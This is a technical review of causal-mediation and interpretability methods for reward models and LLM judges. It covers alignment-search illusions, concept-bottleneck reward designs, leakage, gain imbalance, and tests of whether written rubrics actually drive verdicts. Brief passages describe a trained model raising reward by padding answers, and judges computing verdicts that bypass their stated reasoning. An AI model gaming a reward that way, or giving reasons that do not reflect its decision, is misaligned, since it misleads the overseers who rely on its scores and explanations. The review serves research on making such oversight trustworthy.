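Because the search looks for any direction that produces the predicted output, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal runs through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected*, because it does not affect the output. h₂ could change the output but is *dormant*, because it is always zero. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching h₃ gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the combined direction of h₁ and h₂ gives h = (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2·2 + 1 = 5. This second patch picks up the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and changes the output through the dormant one.

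They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completes sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, then name John again as he hands something over, and stop before naming the recipient. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Their variable was whether that name comes first or second. They trained one direction in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched each direction, its connected part alone, and the whole component. For the feed-forward layer, the connected part is the part that the layer's output weights don't cancel. For the residual stream, it is the part that three important later attention heads can read.

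| What they patched | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The residual stream direction still works after its disconnected part is removed, but the feed-forward direction loses most of its effect. In a placebo test, Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The effect of the original feed-forward direction therefore can't be evidence of anything the layer had learned.

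Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. They calculate that the test would also reject h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Only part of h₃ is connected to the output in the sense the test requires, and patching that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

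That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace it spans, which means scaling it back to length 1, and the output is then 5. Doing the same with the suspicious direction also gives 5, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this example. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the feed-forward layer has 768 outputs. Makelov and colleagues also accept that the labels in their small network are partly a matter of convention, since rotating its hidden layer swaps the two directions.

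Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the evidence from GPT-2. The feed-forward direction flipped only about 4% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find the variable at all. In their own replication, interventions flipped 4% of answers in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so shifting a preference by half is substantial even if few answers flip. Partial shifts do matter for a reward model, because the score itself is the outcome. Both groups still agree that the residual-stream direction works, and a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the feed-forward direction.

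Makelov and colleagues also trained directions to change a recalled fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, using one pair of facts at a time. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way only needs to satisfy a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer". They recommend training on many examples and testing on others.

The problem is acute at a linear reward head, where every direction perpendicular to the weight vector w is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the score. For example, if a state has two numbers and the score is the second, answers with states (0, 0) and (1, 0) have equal scores. Patching from the second answer into the first along (1, 1)/√2 gives (0.5, 0.5) and raises the score by half a point, although swapping the whole state would leave the score unchanged.

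Comparing a patch with a swap of the whole component is therefore an easy check, but a mismatch has two possible explanations. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers the score by half a point, so one could also describe the state as holding two mediators that cancel. Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common in trained networks, and they recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a token must pass through.

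### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues raise a more general objection. They prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, then under a few conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that every possible output can be produced from some state of each layer, and that the layers can accommodate the algorithm's order of steps.

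The reason is that a sufficiently flexible map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a different state, the map can identify the input, store the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and turn each swapped combination into a state that leads to the required output. The algorithm's structure is then in the map and need not be in the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an old philosophical dispute about whether almost any physical system can count as running almost any program. Philosophers had presumed that requiring the right causal behavior would rule such cases out.

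The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the same name-prediction task with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models of every size when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. In a simpler task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, a linear map did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. This seemed to show where the network held the variables, but the difference disappeared with the flexible map.

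Two findings make this problem less serious. Accuracy with linear maps followed the Pythia model's real ability much more closely, so restricting the map helps. And when the training and test sentences used different names, the flexible map failed on the test sentences. An explanation that works only for the names in its training data hasn't captured name order. The ordinary held-out sentences, which shared names with the training set, did not expose this failure. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but does not guarantee that it will work on new inputs.

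*Parasite Features* (2026) finds that even some kinds of linear map can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher hypothesized. In one case, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether its verb was singular or plural. A map trained to find helpfulness in a reward model could similarly connect politeness to the score. Such a result wouldn't prove that the model lacks the real feature, which it may represent in a way a linear map can't find. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

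For a reward model, the matching control is to repeat the search on a copy with random weights. If "helpfulness" fits that copy as well as it fits the trained model, the search, not training, produced the accuracy. The researcher can also keep the trained model and search for a deliberately wrong algorithm, such as one in which a nonsense variable affects the score.

### Several explanations can pass

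Even with linear maps and perfect accuracy, an explanation may not be unique. For the two-activation network, call the sum of helpfulness and length "effort" and their difference "concision":

E = H + L, C = H − L, S = 1.5E + 0.5C

This algorithm matches a₁ to effort and a₂ to concision, and it predicts all 16 swaps of either variable correctly. The algorithm with helpfulness and length also predicts every swap. No interchange intervention can distinguish the two, because both accurately describe the same arithmetic in different coordinates.

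*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* argues that this is a general difficulty, and Sutter and colleagues cite it as showing that many algorithms can align with one network. Wu and colleagues give the example of a function that computes x − x + x, which copies its input. One can credit either positive term with the copying. They attribute such cases partly to linear algebra having no preferred set of axes.

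A name can be wrong even when more than one algorithm fits the model. In both algorithms, a₁ is the sum of helpfulness and length, so calling it "helpfulness" is false. Which algorithm to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to stop rewarding padding needs a variable that changes only with length, but effort and concision may be more convenient for finding which activations to edit.

Mediation tests can't distinguish two concepts that always vary together in the test data. If every helpful answer is also polite and every unhelpful one is rude, a variable for politeness passes every test that a variable for helpfulness does. To tell them apart, the researcher needs rude but helpful answers and polite but unhelpful ones, not more swaps among the same answers.

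### Choosing the unit

Each test also requires choosing which units to swap. Mueller and colleagues compare the options, and the main trade-off is between units that are easy to list and units that each correspond to a single concept.

| Unit | Readability | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | Poor, because it mixes all concepts | High, because everything passes through it |
| Neuron | Often poor, because one neuron responds to unrelated things | Low if the concept spreads over many neurons |
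| Attention head | Usually poor, because most heads have several roles | Low if several heads share the work |
| Direction | Good | Misses a concept that needs several dimensions |
| Sparse feature | Good, but the description may be wrong | Loses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct |
| Subspace of several dimensions | Good if the hypothesis behind it is right | Higher than for one direction |

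Layers, neurons and heads are parts of the model, so researchers can test them one by one without training anything. Testing every group of neurons quickly becomes impractical, since even 20 neurons form more than a million groups. There are infinitely many directions and subspaces, so researchers have to find them by fitting, and the fitted variable may reflect something the model didn't contain.

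The name-order variable in GPT-2 shows how much the result can depend on the unit tested. Wu and colleagues searched for the variable in the attention heads of the layer where it emerges. Each head alone gave an interchange accuracy of 0%. The two most important heads together gave less than 20%, and the output of the whole attention block gave about 48%. A researcher who tested only single heads would have concluded that this layer played no part. However, testing larger units doesn't prevent false positives. Makelov and colleagues also found the dormant-pathway effect in subspaces of 100 dimensions, where it was slightly stronger.

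Mueller and colleagues suggest sparse features or similar directions for researchers who don't yet know which concepts matter, and subspaces found by alignment search for those testing a specific hypothesis. "Helpfulness raises this score" is a specific hypothesis, so their advice would be to use subspaces. Finding these subspaces requires pairs of responses that differ in helpfulness and, ideally, nothing else, which is hard to achieve for such a broad quality. Subspaces are also the units most exposed to flexible fitting, so they need the strictest placebos.

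All of these units assume that the model represents a concept linearly, or nearly so. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in the length of a vector, regardless of its direction. If a reward model represented helpfulness that way, swapping along any single direction could miss it, and the failure would be better evidence that the unit was unsuitable than that helpfulness doesn't affect the score.

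## Reward models built to score through concepts

To test whether an ordinary reward model uses helpfulness to score responses, researchers first have to find the activations that represent it. Some developers avoid this search by building a reward model that rates named concepts and then calculates the score from the ratings. In the strictest designs, the response can affect the score only through the ratings, so together they must mediate its whole effect, even if they don't measure what their names suggest.

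### How the designs calculate a score

A *concept bottleneck* predicts human-readable concepts from an input and computes its output from those predictions alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for a reward model called CB-RM. CB-RM gives each response ten concept values, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. A separate network, the *gate*, sets the weight of each concept from the prompt alone, so correctness can count for more in a mathematics problem than in a poem. GPT-4o provided the training labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. Labeling every pair on every concept would be expensive, so the researchers requested the labels they expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. CB-RM learned the concepts faster this way than with randomly chosen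 labels, and it predicted preferences about equally well either way.

ArmoRM, the 2024 model with 19 attribute ratings, has a similar structure. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as using linear heads to compute the ratings from the frozen activations of an ordinary reward model, and a gate to combine them. Laguna and colleagues object that some of ArmoRM's attributes are redundant, that the labels are spread unevenly across datasets, and that the ratings themselves have not been evaluated.

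ProbeRM, the model that Wang and colleagues propose, has no gate. They trained a Qwen3 language model on preference pairs, froze it, and fitted five linear heads for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the context and tone of the request. Two other language models supplied the target ratings for 18,800 responses. Each head computes

sₖ = 1 + 4σ(wₖ·z + bₖ)

which always lies between 1 and 5. The vector z contains activations from six layers, 30,720 numbers in the smaller version of the model, and all five heads use it. The reward is the average of the five ratings.

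SARM, the sparse-feature model from Zhang and colleagues, cuts the language model off at its middle layer. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns the last token's activations at that layer into features, and the score is a weighted sum of the active features.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put an ordinary reward head and several attribute heads on the same final state h. Their model, SMORM, can score responses with the ordinary head, the average attribute rating, or the average of the two. If it uses the ordinary head alone, changing the attribute ratings does not change the score. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score from the ordinary head guarantees a minimum average attribute rating, but this is an association between two outputs of the model rather than mediation.

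In the formulas below, x is the prompt and y is the response. The letters c, a and s stand for concept ratings, and z stands for sparse features.

| Design | Score | Route that avoids the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| CB-RM | Σ wₖ(x)·cₖ(x, y) | None for the response |
| ArmoRM, in outline | Σ gₖ(x)·aₖ(x, y) | None for the response |
| ProbeRM | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅)/5 | None |
| SARM | Σ wᵢ·zᵢ | None |
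| SMORM, attribute heads | Average of the ratings aₖ | None |
| SMORM, ordinary head | w·h | The only route |
| SMORM, both | Average of the two scores above | The ordinary head |

A sum over sparse features can also explain a reward model that doesn't use them to score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, call such a sum a scorecard:

R̂ = Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c

This is the sum of feature contributions introduced earlier, where fᵢ is a feature's strength, ωᵢ is its effect on the score per unit, and c is a constant. It leaves out the reconstruction error, which adds w·(h − ĥ) to the real score without passing through the features. Beigi and colleagues train the autoencoder to keep this term small, but it doesn't have to be zero, so the scorecard only approximates the score. They also apply the scorecard to a reward function inferred from how RLHF changed a language model's responses. This function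 approximates the original reward, with a correlation of 0.89 or more.

### What closing the other routes proves

If a researcher changes the response but holds every concept value fixed, a bottleneck model's score can't change. The direct effect is therefore zero by construction, and the proportion mediated by all the concepts together is 100%. This result doesn't depend on what the concepts mean, so it would still hold if a developer swapped the names "safety" and "verbosity".

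Suppose a reward model averages two ratings. Its accuracy rating is correct, but its helpfulness rating equals true helpfulness plus half a point for every unit of length:

"helpfulness" = H + 0.5L

| Answer | True helpfulness | Extra length | "Helpfulness" | "Accuracy" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Padded | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Improved | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

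Padding raises the reward by half a point. If a researcher gives the padded answer the original's helpfulness rating, the reward returns to 3.5, so a mediation test attributes the whole effect to "helpfulness". The explanation "this answer is more helpful" is still false. The padded and improved answers have identical ratings, so no test that uses only the ratings and the reward can distinguish them. The researcher has to change only the text's length and check whether the helpfulness rating changes.

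This is *leakage*, where a concept variable contains information beyond the concept it is named after and the score uses that information. Comparing the ratings with true helpfulness may not reveal the problem. If helpfulness and length are independent and have equal variance, the rating in this example correlates with true helpfulness at 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Even with this high correlation, a language model trained on the reward could still raise it by writing longer answers.

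Leakage can also occur through small differences in concept values that disappear when the values are rounded to measure accuracy. Suppose a model gives a short, helpful answer a helpfulness value of 0.90 and a long, equally helpful one 0.95. Both round to "helpful", so the measured concept accuracy is 100%. But if the concept has a weight of 20, the longer answer gains one point, which gives it a 73% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

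The training method can encourage this. Laguna and colleagues train CB-RM on preferences and concept labels together, weighting the two objectives equally by default. Any extra information in a concept value that helps predict preferences lowers the preference part of the loss. Wang and colleagues fit ProbeRM's heads to the ratings alone, which removes that incentive from the heads. But they had already trained the underlying model on preferences, and the target ratings may depend on length, like the confounded labels discussed earlier.

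Laguna and colleagues suspect another kind of leakage, from the language model that supplies the activations. Activations from a model that had probably been trained on their dataset showed strong correlations between concepts, and adding concept labels didn't improve performance. To avoid this, they used Llama 2, which came out before the dataset.

### Features whose meaning can move

SARM has a different weakness, which is that the texts that activate a feature can change during training. Zhang and colleagues freeze the sparse encoder but train the layers beneath it on preference pairs. They describe the features only after training, which keeps the descriptions up to date but doesn't ensure that each feature still represents one concept.

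The complete SARM model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. With a randomly initialized layer of the same size in place of the pretrained encoder, it still scored 68.4. The pretrained features help, but a model can do well on the benchmark without starting from them, so SARM's high score is weak evidence that its features match their descriptions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the feature most strongly associated with safety by multiplying its weight in the reward head. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. They conclude that the features are causally controllable.

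This is true, but it follows from the scoring formula. Multiplying a weight wᵢ by m changes each score by (m − 1)wᵢzᵢ, so the experiment shows where the feature is active and how strongly. A feature that detected dangerous topics would also be active on the rejected answers to safety prompts. The researchers grouped those answers with the answers to unrelated prompts, where a shift would be harder to see. Comparing preferred and rejected answers to the same safety prompts would be a better test.

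### Gates

A gate that depends only on the prompt gives every response to that prompt the same weights. The difference between two responses' scores is then

r₁ − r₂ = Σ wₖ(x)·(c₁ₖ − c₂ₖ)

The gate can't add information about either response, but it can amplify a leak. Suppose a model's helpfulness value is Q + 0.5L, where Q is overall quality and L is length, and its coherence value is just Q. CB-RM's formula allows negative weights. If the gate sets the weights at 3 for helpfulness and −2 for coherence, the score is

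3(Q + 0.5L) − 2Q = Q + 1.5L

The model rewards quality and length, though someone who looked at its weights would think that it rewards helpfulness and penalizes coherence. The effect of length on the score is three times its effect on the helpfulness value.

The gate also allows a change in the prompt to affect the score without going through the concepts. Adding "explain in detail" to the prompt could change the weights, and so the score, while every concept value stays the same. The claim that the concepts mediate everything therefore applies only to comparisons between responses to the same prompt.

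### Five ratings from one state

ProbeRM's parallel heads can't affect one another, but a change in the response can move all five ratings by altering z. Wang and colleagues tested this with 200 good responses. DeepSeek-4.1-flash made five damaged versions of each, one per concept, and people checked and corrected the edits. In every set, the rating for the damaged concept fell the most. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the ratings as causally faithful.

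Their full results allow a more demanding test. The reward is a plain average of the ratings, so its fall can be split exactly into the parts that came through each rating.

| Damaged concept | Fall in its own rating | Fall in the accuracy rating | Fall in the reward | Share through its own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.102 | 30% |
| Compliance | 0.633 | 0.332 | 0.403 | 31% |
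| Clarity | 0.929 | 0.630 | 0.734 | 25% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 0.059 | 0.085 | 33% |
| Fidelity | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.128 | 27% |

If each edit had lowered all five ratings equally, the rating it targeted would have accounted for 20% of the fall. The targeted ratings accounted for a little more than that, and the other four together accounted for at least two-thirds of the fall for every edit. Making a response less clear lowered its accuracy rating by 0.630, about four times as much as making it less accurate did. The clarity edits lowered each of the five ratings more than any other edit did.

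Some of this spillover may be legitimate, since a badly organized answer can fail to follow instructions and the clarity edits may have done more damage. But a user who saw a low accuracy rating could not safely conclude that the response contained errors. DeepSeek-4.1-flash was also one of the two models that supplied the training ratings, so the edits may reflect the understanding of the concepts that the heads learned.

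Each head contains some information specific to its target. Wang and colleagues removed from each rating the part predictable from the average of the other four, and did the same for the target ratings. The remainder of each rating still correlated with the remainder of its target, at 0.59 to 0.79.

ProbeRM's five concept heads rank responses only slightly better than a single head trained to predict the average target. Across four benchmarks, the five heads averaged 66.0% with the smaller model and 68.1% with the larger one, compared with 65.9% and 67.0% for the single head. Since a model with no separate concepts can rank responses nearly as well, ProbeRM's benchmark results provide little evidence about whether its explanations are right.

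### Training concepts to carry the effect

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, made mediation part of the training objective. They tested their model, CCW-Net, on controlling a simulated aircraft, driving in a racing game and identifying birds in photographs. CCW-Net is not a reward model, but it has the same basic structure as the reward models above, because its output depends on the input only through named concepts.

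CCW-Net computes one vector for each concept from the last hidden layer of a frozen network. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in that case. An attention layer then computes the output from these vectors. A vector of length zero adds nothing to the output but still takes a share of the attention, so removing a concept also rescales the contributions of the others.

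Let M be the set of concept vectors, h(M) the output, Y the correct output, and 0 the state in which every vector is zero. Let aⱼ be the change in output when only concept j is switched on, starting from 0. Besides the usual losses for the task and the concept labels, CCW-Net has three main causal losses:

- *Necessity* adds up ‖h(M with j switched on) − h(M)‖² over the absent concepts. It penalizes any effect from replacing an absent concept's vector with one that represents the concept as present.
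- *Sufficiency* is ‖h(0) + Σaⱼ − Y‖², with the sum over the present concepts. Their separate contributions should add up to the correct output.
- *Independence* is ‖h(M) − h(0) − Σaⱼ‖², with the sum over all concepts. It penalizes interactions.

An optional loss requires each present concept to contribute at least an equal share, so that no single concept can make the entire contribution. For the necessity loss, a generative model trained on the network's concept vectors supplies plausible vectors for the concepts that are to be switched on.

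### Measuring the share of present concepts

To evaluate the result, Rountree and colleagues estimated interventional effects, in which mediator values are drawn from a distribution. In the aircraft task, one plane follows another, and the four concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. One comparison is between lead pursuit in a climb and lead pursuit in a dive. For each test case, the method draws similar cases from both groups and builds mixtures of their concept vectors. It then switches one concept's vector from a climb case to a dive case and records the change in output, except that climb and dive, the two concepts whose labels differ, always switch together. The effect is the average change over many draws and every order of switching.

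The reported figure is the share of the effect that the present concepts carry:

share = (sum of effect sizes for present concepts) / (sum of effect sizes for all concepts)

| Task | CCW-Net with causal losses | CCW-Net without them | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Racing game | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Bird photographs | Not trained | 91.3% | 41.6% |

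The comparison model was CW-Net, an earlier design, for the two control tasks and a standard concept bottleneck for the birds. All the models predicted their concepts well. On the aircraft task, CW-Net identified the type of pursuit with 91.2% accuracy and climbing or diving with 98.2%, while CCW-Net exceeded 95% and 99%. For the birds, concept accuracy was 97.7% in the standard bottleneck and 99.6% in CCW-Net. But CW-Net's results of 50.0% on the aircraft task and 33.1% on the racing game are what an even spread over all the concepts would produce, since two of four concepts are present in the first and one of three in the second.

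Most of the improvement came from the architecture. On the aircraft task, the causal losses account for 6.4 points of the 44.5-point gap, and the 95% intervals for CCW-Net with and without them overlap slightly. The new design can also reduce accuracy. In the racing game, its squared error was 0.0419, about 28 times the earlier design's 0.0015, although both designs could complete the task.

The bird result needs more caution. Rountree and colleagues used a different test, setting each concept to "absent" and measuring the change in output. In CCW-Net, an absent concept's vector is already close to zero, so setting it to zero does almost nothing. They also weighted the concept labels at 1 when training CCW-Net but at only 0.01 when training the standard bottleneck. The gap between 91.3% and 41.6% may therefore partly reflect how strongly training pushed each model to represent absent concepts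 as absent.

A high share doesn't rule out leakage either. In the aircraft task, the effect of the lead pursuit vector comes from comparisons in which the plane switches from climbing to diving while the label "lead pursuit" stays the same. Any resulting change in the vector that moves the output counts in the model's favor, because lead pursuit is present. The change might reflect a real difference between pursuit in a climb and pursuit in a dive, or information about diving might have leaked into the pursuit vector. Each vector in this task has 16 numbers, which is enough to encode both. The 94.5% figure shows that the effect passes through the vectors of present concepts, but not that each vector represents only its own concept.

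### Noisy labels

Rountree and colleagues also added noise to 10% of the concept labels. In the version of CCW-Net they used for this experiment, the share carried by present concepts fell from 97.3% to 71.6% on the aircraft task and from 75.3% to 61.8% in the racing game. Concept accuracy changed by only 0.2 and 1.1 points, so a developer who monitored accuracy alone would have missed the drop.

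Having few labels did much less harm. With labels for only 10% of the data, the share was 93.3% on the aircraft task and 77.9% in the racing game, and both changes were within the variation between training runs. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds for reward models. If it does, a small set of careful labels would be better than a large set of unreliable ones, which would matter for CB-RM and ProbeRM because their labels come from language models. But a language model's errors are probably less random than the noise in this experiment.

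### When a concept is absent

CCW-Net's evaluation assumes that absent concepts should have no effect. This makes sense for an explanation such as "the bird has a yellow belly", but less sense for a reward model, where the absence of an error can be a good reason for a higher score.

Suppose the correct score is 5 for a response without errors and 3 for one with an error. For an error-free response, the necessity loss switches on the concept "contains an error" and penalizes any change in the score. The score should fall by 2, so a perfect model has a loss of 4, while a model that ignores errors has a loss of 0.

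The other losses pull in the opposite direction. Let β be the penalty that the model learns for an error, and suppose that half the responses contain one and that error-free responses always score 5. With the weights used for CCW-Net's control tasks, which are 1 for the task and 0.1 for each causal loss, training minimizes

½[1.1(β − 2)² + 0.1β²]

The minimum is at β = 1.83, slightly below the correct value of 2. If the three losses had equal weights, β would fall to 1.33. The necessity loss can still be useful, because it also discourages effects from concepts that shouldn't matter. In the racing game, present concepts had a share of 77.2% when the necessity loss was the only causal loss, compared with 63.5% with no causal losses.

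The share also depends on wording. Renaming "contains an error" as "free of errors" turns an absent concept into a present one without changing the model's behavior. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study rewards based on written criteria. They avoid this problem by counting a correct "no" as satisfying a negative criterion, such as whether a response contains harmful content.

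For graded ratings like ProbeRM's, "absent" has no clear meaning. A clarity rating of 2 should affect the reward, and so should a rating of 5. Reward scores also have no natural zero from which to measure a concept's contribution. A more suitable requirement is that adding or removing an error changes the score by the right amount, while changing an irrelevant quality leaves it the same.

### Weights and influence

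Each weight in the formulas above is the effect of a one-unit change in a rating on the score. It doesn't measure how far the rating moves when the concept changes, so the weights alone don't show how important each concept is. In ProbeRM, for example, every rating has a weight of one-fifth, but the concepts could still differ in importance.

Fan and colleagues call this movement the *reward gain*. They studied rewards that average a judge model's scores for several criteria. Each score is the logarithm of the odds that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response satisfies the criterion. For criterion k, the gain is

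Δₖ = (average score when satisfied) − (average score when not satisfied)

If a criterion has weight wₖ, satisfying it adds wₖΔₖ to the expected reward. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains Δₖ averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal weights had unequal influence on the reward.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose three criteria have equal weights and gains of 20, 4 and 4. One answer satisfies only the criterion with a gain of 20, and another satisfies both of the others. The second answer meets more criteria, but its reward is lower by (20 − 4 − 4)/3, or 4 points. Fan and colleagues split such differences into three parts:

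reward difference = base signal + gain imbalance + noise

The base signal is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain. Here it is 28/3 ÷ 3, or 3.1 points in favor of the answer that meets more criteria. The imbalance contributes −7.1 points, and the example has no noise. In the paper's data, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favored the better answer, but only 86.4% when it favored the worse one.

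Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain can make rankings less accurate. When Fan and colleagues did this using the true labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies the noise in low-gain criteria relative to the others. If two criteria have gains of 20 and 4 and their scores both have random errors of about 3 points, dividing by the gains leaves errors of 0.15 and 0.75. A small gain may mean that the judge can't assess the criterion well, in which case the criterion should have little influence.

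Clipping every score to a range estimated from the current group of answers worked better than equalizing the gains, raising the share of correctly ranked groups to 77.2%. The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on the clipped scores, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. Mistral-7B's result on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 45.8 when they trained it on unclipped scores.

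Using the benchmark's official importance weights instead of equal ones improved the rankings in four of ten settings, worsened them in four and made no difference in two. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that importance is an unreliable guide to the right weight. But they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria satisfied, which treats all criteria as equally important, so there was little reason to expect the official weights to help.

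A concept's influence also depends on which responses the model compares. A concept with weight wₖ contributes wₖ(c₁ₖ − c₂ₖ) to the difference between two responses' scores, where c₁ₖ and c₂ₖ are their ratings on that concept. If every candidate has the same accuracy rating, accuracy doesn't affect the choice between them, however large its weight. Sparse features that are rarely active also have little effect on most comparisons, even if their weights are large. SARM's feature for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, which is larger in magnitude than the weight of its feature for calculations and programming, but it would hardly affect the ranking of answers to ordinary programming questions. The average magnitude of wₖ(c₁ₖ − c₂ₖ) over real pairs of responses measures a concept's influence better than its weight does.

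## Judges that write a rubric or rationale before the score

In a bottleneck reward model, the response can affect the score only through the ratings. When a language model writes its reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict can depend on those reasons, but it can also depend directly on the response, which is still in the model's context.

### How a written reason can affect a verdict

A *generative reward model* is a language model that gives its judgement as text, usually by comparing two responses. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, describe the usual format. The input x contains the user's request, a rubric and both responses. The model writes an evaluation c, one token at a time, followed by a verdict y that names the better response. A general language model prompted to act as a judge often works the same way. The probability of a verdict is

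P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) · P(y | x, c)

where the sum covers every evaluation the model might write. The last factor depends on both x and c. If replacing c while keeping x fixed changes this factor, the text affects the verdict. If replacing the responses while keeping c fixed changes it, the verdict partly bypasses the text. Both can be true of the same judge.

Written reasoning can clearly affect a model's decisions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt for one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The added reasoning substantially changed which action the model preferred, but had less effect when the model already strongly preferred one.

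Many judges, however, give the verdict first and then a reason, so the reason cannot have caused the verdict.

### Editing the rubric

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested whether twelve language models follow their own intermediate text. The models had 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and none was a reward model. In each of four tasks, the model writes a structure, and a fixed rule determines the answer from it, so there is one correct answer after any edit to the structure.

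| Task | What the model writes first | Final answer | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | True or false for 6–8 rubric items about a student's chemistry answer | Number of true items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Yes or no for 1–7 questions about a claim | Supported or refuted | 178 |
| TabFact | A query to run on a table | True or false | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | The value of each variable as a short program runs | The program's output | 788 |

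If the model's structure was right, the researchers edited it to imply a different answer (a *counterfactual edit*). If it was wrong, they replaced it with the right one (a *correction*). The model then wrote only the final answer, from a prompt that contained the original input and the edited structure in place of its own. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight rubric items true and gave a grade of 7. After the researchers changed one item to false, it gave a 6.

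The table shows how often the answer matched the structure, averaged over the twelve models.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The paper's own averages for AVeriTeC, the fact-checking task, exclude the largest model and are 0.72 before the edit and 0.49 for both times. Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between these two figures, which is 18 to 24 points in the table for every task except TabFact. They conclude that the structures are "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

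### Bypass or poor arithmetic

The gap would exist even if no model bypassed its structure. Suppose a model always relies on the rubric but miscounts the true items one time in five, at random. Its answer matches the rubric 80% of the time before the edit and 80% of the time after it, but it matches both times in only 64% of cases, a 16-point gap caused entirely by miscounting.

Comparing the "before" and "after" columns avoids this problem. On RiceChem, the average falls by only about five points. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, matched its rubric in 83% of cases before the edit and 83% after it. If its errors were independent, it would match both times in 69% of cases, and it did so in 70%. Its 13-point gap on RiceChem is therefore no evidence of bypass.

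In one of the paper's examples, Qwen-3 8B also gets the arithmetic wrong. It marked four of eight checklist items true but gave a grade of 6, which the paper mistakenly says the checklist supports. When the researchers supplied the correct checklist, with two true items, the model gave a 2.

On CRUXEval, by contrast, the largest model's agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.17. Working out a program's output from an edited trace should be about as hard as working it out from the original, so poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the drop. The model probably computed the output directly from the code. Llama-3.2 3B, which is much worse at predicting what programs do, showed no drop (0.23 before and 0.24 after).

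Knowing which wrong answers the model gave would help separate the two explanations. If an edit lowers the correct grade from 7 to 6, a model that still answers 7 probably ignored the edit, while one that answers 5 probably miscounted. The published tables show only whether each answer matched the structure.

### Edits that contradict the response

A counterfactual edit makes the rubric wrong about the student's answer, but the model can still read the answer itself. If the model rereads it and restores the original grade of 7, it fails the test even though it has graded the student correctly. The standard prompt did not mention that the rubric might have been changed.

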